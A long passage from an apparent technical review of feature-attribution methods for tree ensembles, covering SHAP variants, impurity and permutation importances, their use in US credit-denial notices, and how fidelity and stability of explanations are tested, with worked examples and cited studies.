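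Kumar and colleagues also show that conditional values depend on which features the user includes in the explanation. Suppose the records for the original fever-and-cough tree contain two temperature readings that always agree, and a patient has both symptoms. If the explanation includes only one reading, fever and cough get 30 each. If it includes both, each reading gets 13.3 and cough gets 33.3. Cough is now the top feature, although the model and the patient are the same. One remedy they discuss is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects, but this requires knowing what causes what.

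Conditional values are also hard to estimate, because every possible set of known features needs its own conditional average. Zhou and colleagues first fit a single surrogate tree to the model's outputs. At each split, they train further models to predict which branch a case would take, given the known features. This avoids the false assumption that features are independent, and the values were more accurate in their simulations. But the explanation now depends on the surrogate tree and the extra models, any of which could be wrong.

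The main objection to interventional values, as to KernelSHAP, is that they depend on inputs that cannot occur. In the example with the copied feature, they include the model's output for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. This is harmless while the model ignores x₂, but suppose one mistyped record in a very large dataset led the tree to add a leaf that outputs 5 for this combination. Every correctly recorded case would get the same output as before, but for a case where both features are 1, the interventional score for x₁ would fall from 0.5 to −0.75, and the score for x₂ would rise from 0 to 1.25. These scores describe the function accurately and could help a developer find the faulty leaf, but they would be a poor explanation of why an ordinary case got a 1.

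Implementation invariance does not remove every arbitrary choice, either. If two features are identical in the training data, the choice between them is arbitrary, and training could produce a model that outputs x₁ or one that outputs x₂. These models agree on every case that can occur, but they are not strictly equivalent because their outputs would differ if x₁ and x₂ differed. Interventional values give all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second, while conditional values are 0.25 for each feature in both models. Interventional values therefore depend on the arbitrary choice between copies, although they do not depend on the equally arbitrary order of the tests.

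A practical compromise is to group features that carry nearly the same information and explain each group as a single feature. Together, x₁ and x₂ get 0.5 under both methods, and the two temperature readings count as one fever feature worth 30. The user still has to decide how closely related features must be to be grouped, and the methods will still disagree somewhat when groups are correlated with each other.

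### Reasons for denying credit

US lenders have to make these choices when they turn down an applicant. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. In its official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons and sets no fixed number, but advises against giving more than four.

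An adverse action notice can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions. But the notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

A notice therefore needs a short list of factors, without scores. For the applicant with high debt and low income, the lender could name both factors without ranking them. With 50 features and room for four reasons, which reasons the applicant sees depends on the ranking. If lenders used path-dependent TreeSHAP, two applicants with the same records and scores could receive different reasons because their lenders' trees ran the tests in a different order. It is hard to defend giving them different reasons when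 the order affected neither decision.

Conditional values have a different drawback here, since they could name a factor that the model never used. A feature can hardly be a principal reason for a denial if changing it would leave every score the same. Interventional values avoid this, so they are the better choice for a notice, preferably with closely related features grouped. Without grouping, three similar measures of debt might split the attribution and all rank below fourth, even if debt as a whole was the main reason. A notice explains why an applicant was not approved, so approved applicants are a natural background for comparison. If a score of 1 means rejection in the lending example and everyone else is approved, this background gives income −0.54 and debt −0.47, the same order as before.

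The rules on credit discrimination have changed recently, but the duty to give reasons remains. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* dealt specifically with denials based on complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the withdrawal notice did not question the content of any of them. The withdrawal also left the regulation itself in force.

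The bureau then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, none of which concerns denial notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its effects. This weakens one legal reason for lenders to look for features that stand in for race or sex, which conditional values can help find. Two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

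From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A list of data needs no ranking, so a bank could comply without Shapley values. But for a tree ensemble, "used" could mean every feature that any tree might test, or only the features on this applicant's decision paths. An error in a feature outside those paths could have affected the denial only if correcting another feature would have sent the applicant down a different branch.

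## Do split-based importances show what the model uses?

Most people who want to know which features an ensemble relies on overall start with the ranking their software provides. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee noted that XGBoost, scikit-learn and the R package gbm all rank features by default by how much the splits on each one reduced the training error. Like path-dependent TreeSHAP, this ranking depends on the order of a tree's tests. It also depends on the training data, including any noise the trees have fitted.

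### Four ways to rank features

The version for random forests is the mean decrease in impurity (MDI). Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a node are. For a quantity it is the variance, and for classes it can be the entropy or the Gini index, both of which are zero when every case belongs to the same class. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, define the importance of a feature X in a forest of N trees as

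MDI(X) = (1/N) × Σ p(t) × [ i(t) − (p(t_L)/p(t)) × i(t_L) − (p(t_R)/p(t)) × i(t_R) ],

where the sum runs over every node t, in any tree, that splits on X. Here i is the impurity, p is the share of training cases that reach a node, and t_L and t_R are the two nodes below t.

As calculated earlier, the variance in the fever-first tree is 1,200 before the first split. After the split on fever, it is 0 without a fever and 1,600 with one, which averages 800, so fever gets 400. The cough split removes the remaining 800, so cough gets 800.

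For boosted trees, the equivalent score is gain, which adds up the reductions in training loss. The other two scores are split counts and permutation importance, which is the rise in the finished model's error after shuffling a feature's values. For a random forest, the shuffling is usually done on each tree's out-of-bag cases, which are the ones its bootstrap sample left out.

| Score | Fever | Cough |
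|---|---|---|
| MDI, fever-first tree | 400 | 800 |
| MDI, cough-first tree | 800 | 400 |
| Split count, either tree | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation, either tree | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Shuffling fever changes the output only for patients with a cough who receive a different fever value. They make up a quarter of all patients, and each of their predictions is wrong by 80 points, so the mean squared error rises by 6,400/4 = 1,600. Shuffling cough raises the error by the same amount, because the two symptoms have the same role in the function. MDI, however, is twice as high for whichever symptom the tree tests second. If half the trees in a forest tested fever first and half tested cough first, each symptom would have an MDI of 600.

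Gain can also fall when a model starts to rely on a feature more. In the earlier variant where a cough always adds 10 points and the tree tests for it first, the gain for cough drops from 800 to 625, while the gain for fever rises from 400 to 800. In the original four-leaf version of this example by Lundberg and colleagues, the split count for cough also falls, from two to one. Permutation importance correctly rises for cough, from 1,600 to 2,050, and stays at 1,600 for fever. The average size of the SHAP values also rises for cough, from 20 to 25, and stays at 20 for fever.

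### Records of training

MDI, gain and split counts describe how the training algorithm built the trees. A tree predicts using only its tests and leaf values, so deleting the stored impurities would not change any output. A split count of zero shows that a feature cannot affect predictions, because no tree tests it, but a positive score is harder to interpret.

A split can reduce impurity without affecting the model's decisions. Suppose a node in a classification tree holds 100 patients, 75 of them at high risk, and a split divides them into two groups of 50, with 90% and 60% at high risk. The split lowers the variance from 0.1875 to 0.165, and this raises its feature's importance. But if the tree outputs the most common class, both leaves output "high risk", as the node would have done without the split.

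A feature can also matter a lot to the function yet have almost no MDI. The previous section described two identical features, x₁ and x₂, and a tree that outputs x₁ except in one leaf. That leaf was created by a single mistyped record and outputs 5 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. In a very large dataset, the split on x₂ affects a tiny share of the training cases, so its MDI is close to zero. Its permutation importance is 6.25, compared with 4.25 for x₁, because shuffling x₂ sends a quarter of the cases to the faulty leaf. MDI misses the function's dependence on x₂, while permutation importance exaggerates how much that dependence matters for correctly recorded cases.

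### Features with many distinct values

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) warned in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* that forest importances are unreliable when features differ in scale of measurement or number of categories. A feature with more possible splits has more chances to reduce the training error by luck. In a node with n cases, a continuous feature has n − 1 possible splits, while a yes-or-no feature has one.

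*Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) shows how large this advantage can become. If no feature is related to the outcome, the probability that the root splits on a continuous feature instead of a categorical one approaches 1 as the dataset grows. The paper also considers an outcome equal to X + Z + noise, where X is continuous, Z takes two values, and each term has variance 1. X and Z contribute equally, so a fair score would give them equal importance. But in fully grown trees, X gets two thirds of the total importance and Z gets one third, however large the dataset.

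The extra third comes from the noise. Once a tree has split on Z, every case in a node has the same value of Z, so the tree cannot split on Z again. But a fully grown tree keeps splitting until no variance is left in its leaves, so it has to use X to fit the noise, and MDI adds that variance to X's importance.

The proposed correction adds a tiny random number to each value of a categorical feature before training, which gives it as many possible splits as a continuous one. X and Z then each get half of the importance. The noise still adds to the total, but now equally for both features.

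In one simulation with 200 cases, only five of the 25 continuous features and five of the 25 yes-or-no features affected the outcome. The correction raised the AUC, here the probability that a feature with a real effect ranks above one without, from 0.80 to 0.94 for random forests. It hardly changed the rankings from XGBoost. On 51 real datasets, the correction left prediction errors essentially unchanged. However, it requires training a new model, so it cannot explain a forest that is already in use.

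### Noise that ranks high

MDI is also computed on the same data the algorithm used to choose the splits. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) shows the effect on Titanic passenger records. Loecher trained a random forest to predict survival from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, an arbitrary number. The ID received a sizeable MDI, even when he shuffled the IDs. Out-of-bag permutation importance correctly indicated that the ID did not help predict survival.

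The problem is worst in deep trees with small leaves, according to *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019). A split near the root is based on many cases, while one near the bottom may separate a handful of passengers whose IDs happen to correlate with their outcomes. Averaging over trees does not remove the error. Chance splits in different trees can cancel out in a forest's predictions, but not in MDI, because a split's contribution to MDI is never negative.

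SHAP values share this weakness. In Loecher's forest, the passenger ID also had a clearly non-zero average SHAP score. He then simulated 120 cases with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, none related to the outcome. MDI and SHAP both gave higher scores to the continuous feature and to the categorical features with many categories. When he made the two-category feature the only one related to the outcome, its average MDI was still the lowest of the five. SHAP did somewhat better, but the gap between its scores for that feature and for the irrelevant ones was moderate.

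A larger simulation had 1,000 cases and 50 features, each with 2 to 51 possible values. Five of the ten features with the fewest values affected the outcome.

| Score | AUC for ranking real effects above noise |
|---|---|
| MDI | 0.10 |
| SHAP, training cases only | 0.56 |
| Permutation | 0.65 |
| SHAP, all cases | 0.66 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag cases only | 0.73 |
| Best corrected impurity score | 0.92 |

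An AUC of 0.10, far worse than guessing, means that MDI nearly always ranked noise above the real effects. The best correction combines impurity in the training and out-of-bag cases and adjusts for small nodes. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) offer another correction, which is almost as fast as ordinary MDI and scored 0.68 in Loecher's test.

The SHAP score for passenger ID is correct about the model, because the forest tests the ID, and a passenger with a different number could reach different leaves and get a different prediction. Loecher argues that SHAP breaks its own missingness condition by giving a score to a meaningless feature, but that condition covers only features that never change the value function, and the passenger ID does change it. It would still be a mistake to read the score as a fact about survival on the Titanic.

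A permutation importance near zero shows that the ID does not help the forest predict, but the forest may still use it. Shuffling the IDs replaces one arbitrary number with another, which can change many predictions without making them worse on average. The SHAP score is therefore better for detecting whether a model has learned from noise.

Computing SHAP importance only on out-of-bag cases did not solve the problem for the Titanic data, because the average uses absolute values, and even random changes in a prediction have a positive absolute value. Loecher instead multiplies each out-of-bag SHAP value by the actual outcome before averaging. SHAP values unrelated to survival then cancel out, and the importance of the passenger ID disappears.

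He took the idea from a formula in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, which shows that a feature's MDI is its path attribution times the outcome, averaged over the training cases. In the fever-first tree, only patients with both symptoms have a non-zero outcome. Their path attributions are +20 for fever and +40 for cough, so the averages are 20 × 80/4 = 400 and 40 × 80/4 = 800. Using out-of-bag cases in this formula gives a corrected score called MDI-oob.

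Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, keep the splits fixed and calculate how far each SHAP value could move if a few extra cases with unknown outcomes landed in the tree. One extra case barely affects a leaf with 20 positive cases out of 60, whose output could range from 20/61 to 21/61. In a leaf whose only case is positive, the output could fall from 1 to 1/2. SHAP values that depend on tiny leaves therefore get wide ranges, and using the cautious end of each range can reduce the importance of uninformative features. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, two extra cases were enough to make the order of the top two features, glucose and body mass index, uncertain.

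### Correlated features

Features that carry similar information compete for the same splits. In *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 features, 50 correlated with each other and 50 independent. Only six of the correlated features affected the outcome. When the correlations were strong and the outcome was mostly noise, MDI and TreeSHAP ranked the independent features above those six. Permutation importance and MDI-oob still ranked the six first.

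Permutation importance can have the opposite fault. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) found that it favours correlated features, partly because trees tend to select them and partly because of the shuffling. Shuffling one feature breaks its link with the other features as well as with the outcome, so it can test the model on combinations that never occur. Their alternative, conditional permutation, shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar on the related features. Another option is to remove the feature and retrain the model, which *TRIP* (2025) describes as more robust but potentially very computationally intensive.

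These methods measure different things, as the example with two identical temperature readings shows. Suppose half the trees in a forest test fever first and half test cough first, and within each half, equal numbers of trees use each reading.

| Score | First reading | Second reading | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Permutation | 400 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Increase in error after removal and retraining | 0 | 0 | 800 |

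With MDI, the two readings share the 600 that a single fever feature would get. Shuffling one reading affects only half of the trees, so the forest's errors are 40 points instead of 80 and the mean squared error is a quarter as large. Removing one reading and retraining does not increase the error, since the other reading can replace it. Conditional permutation also gives each reading a score of zero, because patients who match on one reading also match on the other.

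A score of zero can help a hospital decide which measurement to stop taking, but it would poorly describe a forest that tests both readings. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* likewise concludes that it depends on the application whether the higher scores for correlated features count as a bias. In genetics, raised scores for several neighbouring markers can help researchers find the variant responsible.

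### When MDI is a Shapley value

MDI began as a rule of thumb, but Sutera and colleagues proved that under certain conditions it is a Shapley value. The players are the features, and the value of a set of features S is the information it gives about the outcome Y:

v(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | S) is the average entropy that remains once the features in S are known.

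In the fever-and-cough data, a quarter of the patients have a score of 80, so the entropy of the score is 0.811 bits. Knowing whether a patient has a fever determines the score for those without one and leaves one bit of uncertainty for the rest, which averages to 0.5 bits. Fever alone therefore reduces the entropy by 0.311 bits, as does cough alone, and together they reduce it by 0.811. Each symptom contributes 0.311 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so both have a Shapley value of 0.406. With entropy as the impurity, MDI is 0.311 for the first symptom tested and 0.5 for the second. A forest that picks the order at random averages these to 0.406 for each symptom.

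Under the conditions of the theorem, a feature's MDI is zero if and only if the feature gives no information about the outcome, whatever else is known. The scores of all the features add up to the total information they hold about the outcome. These strong guarantees concern the outcome in the population. The value function does not include the model, unlike TreeSHAP's, which averages the model's outputs.

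The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The trees choose the feature for each split at random, without comparing candidates.
- All features and the outcome are categorical, and each split creates one branch for every category.
- The impurity is the entropy.
- The trees are fully grown, and there are infinitely many trees and training cases.

The choice of impurity measure matters least, since the result extends to other measures and to regression. The other conditions usually don't hold. A normal random forest compares several features at each node and picks the best, so a strong feature can prevent a slightly weaker one from ever being used. Sutera and colleagues call this masking. An uninformative feature still gets zero importance if the data are unlimited, but a zero no longer proves that a feature is uninformative. Two features that give the same information can also get different scores.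 In an experiment on recognising digits from the seven segments of a display, comparing more candidates at each node moved importance to two segments and away from the others.

Continuous features break another of the theorem's conditions. In a fully grown tree with only categorical features, unlimited data would put unlimited cases in every leaf, and the noise would average out. With a continuous feature, the tree can keep splitting until each leaf holds a single case. This is why Li and Melikechi found that splits on X fit the noise however much data there is, and why the theorem doesn't apply to a feature like the passenger ID. Boosted trees depart further from the conditions, since only the first tree fits the original outcome.

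### Local MDI

Sutera and colleagues also divided MDI among individual cases. Local MDI follows an input down its path and credits each feature with the fall in impurity from the node that tests it to the next node on the path. For a forest, it averages these credits over the trees. The calculation needs only the impurities saved during training. For the fever-first tree, with variance as the impurity, it gives these scores:

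| Patient | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | −400 | +1,600 |
| Fever only | −400 | +1,600 |
| Cough only | +1,200 | 0 |
| Neither | +1,200 | 0 |
| Average | 400 | 800 |

The averages equal the global MDI scores. The negative score for fever means that outcomes vary more among patients with a fever than among all patients, so finding the fever made this patient's outcome harder to predict, until the cough test removed the uncertainty. Patients with both symptoms and patients with only a fever get identical explanations, although their predictions are 80 and 0, because local MDI measures how much uncertainty a test removed, not which way it moved the prediction.

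With completely random trees and the other ideal conditions, local MDI is also a Shapley value. On images of handwritten digits, the sizes of its scores correlated closely with those from path attribution and TreeSHAP. All 64 features are pixels on the same scale, so the bias towards features with many values could have little effect there.

### MDI+ and Local MDI+

Agarwal and colleagues treat a decision tree as a linear regression. Each split becomes a variable that is positive for training cases on one side, negative for those on the other and zero for cases that never reach the node. A regression on these variables reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. A feature's MDI, divided by the variance of the outcome, is the R-squared of the predictions made from that feature's splits alone. In the fever-first tree, the fever split alone predicts 40 with a fever and 0 without, which gives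 an R-squared of 400/1,200, or one third. The R-squared for the cough split is two thirds.

This makes the weakness of MDI easy to see, since it is an R-squared measured on the training data. MDI+ replaces it with a better test:

1. Turn each tree's splits into variables, and add the original values of the features those splits use.
2. Fit a new regression on all the cases, with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients.
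3. For each feature, predict every case from that feature's variables alone, using coefficients estimated without that case.
4. Score these predictions against the actual outcomes, using R-squared or another measure, and average over the trees.

In simulations based on real data, MDI+ often separated real effects from noise more than 10% better than the next best method. Agarwal and colleagues also used it to find which of 5,000 genes predict how cancer cells respond to 24 drugs, with data from only 472 cell lines. They repeated the analysis on 32 random divisions of the data. For 22 of the drugs, MDI+ had the fewest different genes in its top ten across the 32 divisions.

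The second step produces a new model, called RF+. It improved test R-squared over the ordinary forest for 17 of the 18 drugs whose responses the forest could predict reasonably well, by an average of 4.4%. This is useful to researchers looking for genes, because a better model is a better guide to the biology. But using RF+ to explain an ordinary forest means explaining one model with a different one, which Rudin warns against. The objection doesn't apply to people who also make their predictions with RF+.

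*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to single predictions. It fits a similar regression and scores each feature by summing its terms for that case, where each term is a coefficient times the value of a variable. Without the penalty and the added features, these sums would be path attributions. The scores therefore have a direction, unlike those of local MDI, and the method also works for boosted trees.

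They compared it with LIME, TreeSHAP and local MDI on forests trained on 12 public datasets, six for regression and six for classification. For each training case, they kept the features a method ranked highest and replaced the others with their averages. They then trained a new forest on the altered data and measured how well it predicted the original test cases. The table shows each method's average rank across the datasets, where 1 is best.

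| Method | Top 10% of features kept | Top 20% | Top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| LIME | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| Local MDI | 3.75 | 3.83 | 3.50 |

Local MDI+ ranked first on nearly every dataset, and it also led when the model was a boosted ensemble. These ranks are strong evidence that it finds features that help predict the outcome, but weaker evidence about what the original forest used. The test discards that forest and trains another, so a method could do well by picking useful features that the original forest barely used.

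Liang and colleagues also trained five forests on the same data with different random seeds. Local MDI+ was the most consistent method: it selected the fewest distinct features for each case across the five forests. This consistency is an advantage for someone studying the data, because the data did not change. But the five forests were different models, and if one used a feature that another did not, faithful explanations of the two would have to differ.

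The passenger ID shows that the two goals can conflict. If the Titanic forest changed its prediction for a passenger because of the ID, an explanation faithful to the forest should include the ID. But in the test with retrained forests, a method that included it would fill one of its places with a feature that has no predictive value, and could do worse than a method that left it out.

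## How fidelity is tested and what the tests have found

An explanation has high fidelity if it matches what the model does, even when the model's predictions are wrong. Fidelity tests keep the model fixed, or at least measure how explanations change along with it, unlike the retraining test in which Local MDI+ came first. Each kind of fidelity test uses a different stand-in for the correct explanation.

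| Test | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate agreement | How closely a simple model imitates the original near an input | The explanation is itself a model, and the neighbourhood is suitable |
| Adding up | Whether the scores sum to the output minus the average output | The purpose of an explanation is to divide up that difference |
| Deletion (ablation) | How much the output changes when the tester hides the top-ranked features | The replacement values are suitable |
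| Recovery | Whether the explanation finds the features that determine the outcome in artificial data | The model learned to use those features |
| Stability | How much the explanation changes between runs, similar inputs or retrained models | A good explanation would stay the same |

LIME's local R-squared is a test of surrogate agreement. SHAP scores cannot take this test, because they make no predictions.

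In a recovery test, the model's mistakes can look like the explanation's. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then trained a linear model on a health survey with many other features. As they made the true relationship more curved, the linear model gave more weight to irrelevant features. A faithful explanation of that model has to include those features, so it would do badly on a recovery test.

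### Why adding up proves little

The Shapley formula guarantees that SHAP scores pass the adding-up test, so passing it is no evidence that SHAP divides the credit correctly.

For a patient with both symptoms in the fever-and-cough tree, the scores must add up to 60. The Shapley values (+30 and +30) and the path attributions (+20 and +40) both pass this test, but so would +1,000 for fever and −940 for cough. A method could give every feature except the last a random score, give the last one the remainder, and always pass.

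### What deletion tests share with the methods they judge

A tree needs a value for every feature it splits on, so a tester who hides a feature has to replace its value. Lundberg and colleagues tried replacing it with the feature's mean, with values from random training cases, and with an estimate based on the other features. Using random training values matches the value function of interventional SHAP, and using the estimate is close to that of conditional SHAP.

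How the tester replaces a hidden feature can decide which method scores better. The earlier model, for example, outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, an exact copy of x₁. When both are 1, interventional SHAP gives x₁ all the credit, while conditional SHAP divides it equally. If the tester replaces x₁ with random values, the average output falls from 1 to 0.5, but replacing x₂ has no effect, so the interventional scores look correct. If the tester instead estimates each hidden feature from its copy, hiding either one has no effect, so the equal scores look correct. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that estimating hidden features this way favours methods that credit correlated features.

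Replacing a feature with its mean causes a different problem in trees. A symptom coded as 0 or 1 has a mean of 0.5 if half of the patients have it, and trees often split such a feature at 0.5 too. Whether the patient then counts as having the symptom depends on how the software handles ties.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that fidelity metrics ranked explanation methods differently, particularly when a metric worked in much the same way as the method it was used to evaluate. A comparison that uses only a few similar metrics can therefore favour one method.

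A test and a method can measure different things even when they share a value function. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) selected the Faithfulness Estimate metric as well suited to tabular classification. This metric compares the features' scores with the changes in output when features are altered, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Suppose a headache adds 70 points to the fever-and-cough score, and half of patients have one, independently of the other symptoms. For a patient with all three symptoms, the Shapley values are 30 for fever, 30 for cough and 35 for headache. Replacing either fever or cough alone with random values lowers the average output by 40 points, and replacing headache lowers it by 35. Headache has the largest Shapley value but the smallest effect, so the correlation between Shapley values and effects is −1, the worst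 possible result, even though the Shapley values are exact. This happens because replacing either fever or cough removes their joint effect in full, while the Shapley values divide it between them.

Deleting one feature at a time also misses redundancy. In the original tree, if a patient has neither symptom, hiding just one leaves the output at 0, because the absence of the other guarantees it. Hiding both raises the average output to 20.

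*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four metrics on explanations known to be perfect, and none gave a perfect result. Faithfulness Estimate averaged 0.78 and a similar metric 0.79, while a third indicated very low fidelity. A score of 0.8 on a real model could therefore be due to a flaw in the explanation or in the metric.

### Small changes and steps

Some tests shift a feature slightly instead of hiding it. This works for smooth models, but with trees it has the same problem as a very small neighbourhood in LIME. If a tree outputs 80 above 38 °C and 0 below, adding 0.1 °C doesn't change the score of a patient at 39 °C but raises the score of a patient at 37.95 °C by 80. The result depends mostly on how close the patient is to the threshold. A forest has more thresholds, usually with smaller jumps, but its output is also flat between them.

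If none of the shifts crosses a threshold, the test cannot distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Larger shifts cross more thresholds but may produce implausible cases. A tester who has the trees can read the thresholds from them and move each feature just past the next one, instead of guessing how far to shift it.

### The TreeExplainer benchmark

When Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeExplainer in 2019, they compared eight explanation methods on 21 metrics, using three types of model and three datasets. Eighteen were deletion tests, which covered every combination of keeping or removing the top-ranked features, ranking them by positive, negative or absolute score, and using one of the three kinds of replacement (2 × 3 × 3 = 18). The other three were running time, consistency, and whether the scores add up to the model's output.

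In one of the deletion tests, the program kept the features that an explanation method ranked as raising the output most and replaced the rest with their means. It did this for 11 fractions of the features and measured the area under the resulting curve of outputs. The score was this area averaged over 100 test cases and ten models trained on different splits of the data. TreeExplainer performed best overall on a kidney-disease dataset and two synthetic ones.

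The 21 metrics are less varied than they appear. One is running time, which has nothing to do with fidelity, and two others, adding-up and consistency, are conditions that SHAP satisfies by design. Six of the deletion tests measured the model's accuracy instead of its output, so their results depended partly on the data. The published comparison also rescaled each metric between the worst and best method, which shows the order of the methods but not the size of the gaps. Still, doing well across all three kinds of replacement is better evidence than doing well with one.

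The benchmark left out decision paths, which do not give each feature a score to rank. The results therefore support TreeSHAP over other ways of scoring features, but they do not show whether scores are better than paths.

The user study mentioned earlier, in which Shapley methods matched the consensus of 33 people in all 12 scenarios, also used very simple trees. Each of the four trees calculated a sickness score from fever and cough, and none used a third symptom, headache. Fever and cough added 2 points each. One tree added nothing else, and the other three added 6 more points under different conditions: one if the patient had both symptoms, one if the patient had at least one, and one if the patient had exactly one. People divided the score among the three symptoms for a patient with only a headache, one with a cough and a headache, and one with all three.

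In four of the 12 scenarios, the patient had neither relevant symptom and the score was 0, so there was no credit to divide. In four more, a cough was the only relevant symptom. Only the last four required people to divide credit between two symptoms, which had identical roles in every tree. An equal split was the obvious answer, and any method that treats interchangeable features equally would give it. Path attribution failed in several scenarios because it does not treat such features equally. The study shows that people dislike credit that depends on the order of the tests, but it does not show how they would judge SHAP when features have different roles.

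### Removing three features or 82

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, ran a deletion test on malnutrition data from Madagascar, with 253 records and 83 features. They replaced the top-ranked features with their means and calculated

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x′)| / |f(x)|,

where x is the original case and x′ is the altered one. The table shows averages over 30 test cases.

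| Model and method | Top 3 removed | Top 10 removed | Top 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.757 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.734 |

For XGBoost, removing three features had almost the same effect as removing 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence and conclude that the metric could no longer separate good explanations from bad ones.

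The formula allows a more favourable interpretation. The paper treats a value near 1 as a large shift in the prediction, but in the formula it means that the prediction hardly moved. A value of 0.62 means an average change of 38%, which is more than one would expect if the model were so confident that removing features barely affected it. The top three features may have accounted for the whole change, which would explain why removing 79 more added nothing. In that case SHAP and LIME both found the right features. This explanation fits the rankings, which consistently placed rice production, rainfall and market prices near the top. Removing three random features instead would help to test it, since a value near 1 would show that the top three mattered more.

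The same correction reverses the result for the neural network. LIME's score of 0.984, which Ralinirina and colleagues treat as a success, means that removing its top three features changed the output by less than 2%. Removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%.

TreeSHAP also gave every feature a score of zero for some XGBoost predictions, which the study again attributes to confidence. But because SHAP scores add up to the output minus the average, all zeros should mean the output was exactly average. Checking whether the scores added up to this difference could have shown whether the program was explaining the intended output.

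### Tests across equally accurate models

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested explanations on many models with similar accuracy. For each dataset they trained 85 models from six families, including linear models and neural networks, and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 boosted ensembles for California house prices and 27 models for wine quality, all forests or boosted ensembles.

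They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount, for 50 test cases, and compared the effects with the scores.

| | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between scores and effects | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Cases where the top feature failed to have a larger effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Low-scoring features whose shift still changed the output or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
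| Pairs of models with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |

The correlations in the first row compare the scores with the effects in the same model, so they do not measure agreement between models. Random scores would give a correlation of about zero, so both methods captured some of the effects, though much less on the wine data. Spieker and colleagues attribute the difference to the wine data's correlated chemical measurements. Shifts that don't cross a threshold leave the trees' output unchanged, and the resulting ties may also have contributed.

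LIME's higher correlation on the housing data does not show that it is more faithful in general, because a fixed shift measures how the output changes near the input, which is closer to what LIME is designed to describe. SHAP compares the input with the whole background data. For a patient at 39 °C in the tree with a threshold at 38 °C, SHAP correctly credits the high temperature, although a shift of half a degree would not change the output.

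When SHAP gave two models different top features, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This was not true in 76% of such cases on the housing data and 66% on the wine data. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many of these disagreements came from SHAP rather than from real differences between the models. But these percentages come from the same fixed shifts, so they have the same bias. LIME nearly always chose the same top feature, which could mean that one feature dominated or that LIME hid differences between the models.

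### What a stable explanation proves

Repeating the calculation for the same model and input tests only for sampling noise, which affects LIME but not TreeSHAP. Getting the same result each time is useful but easy to achieve, since even a program that gave one fixed explanation for every input would do so.

Another kind of test adds noise to the input. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, did this with data on customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover. They made 20 copies of each of 100 test cases, with 3% random noise in the numerical features, and calculated

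stability = 1 − (average change in the scores) / (size of the original scores),

with a minimum of 0. Both quantities give the most weight to the top-ranked features. The first two columns below are averages over the three datasets, before any adjustment for unequal class sizes. The last column shows how closely the stability of the SHAP scores followed the stability of the model's predictions.

| Model | Stability with SHAP | Stability with LIME | Correlation with prediction stability |
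|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| CatBoost | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| LightGBM | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

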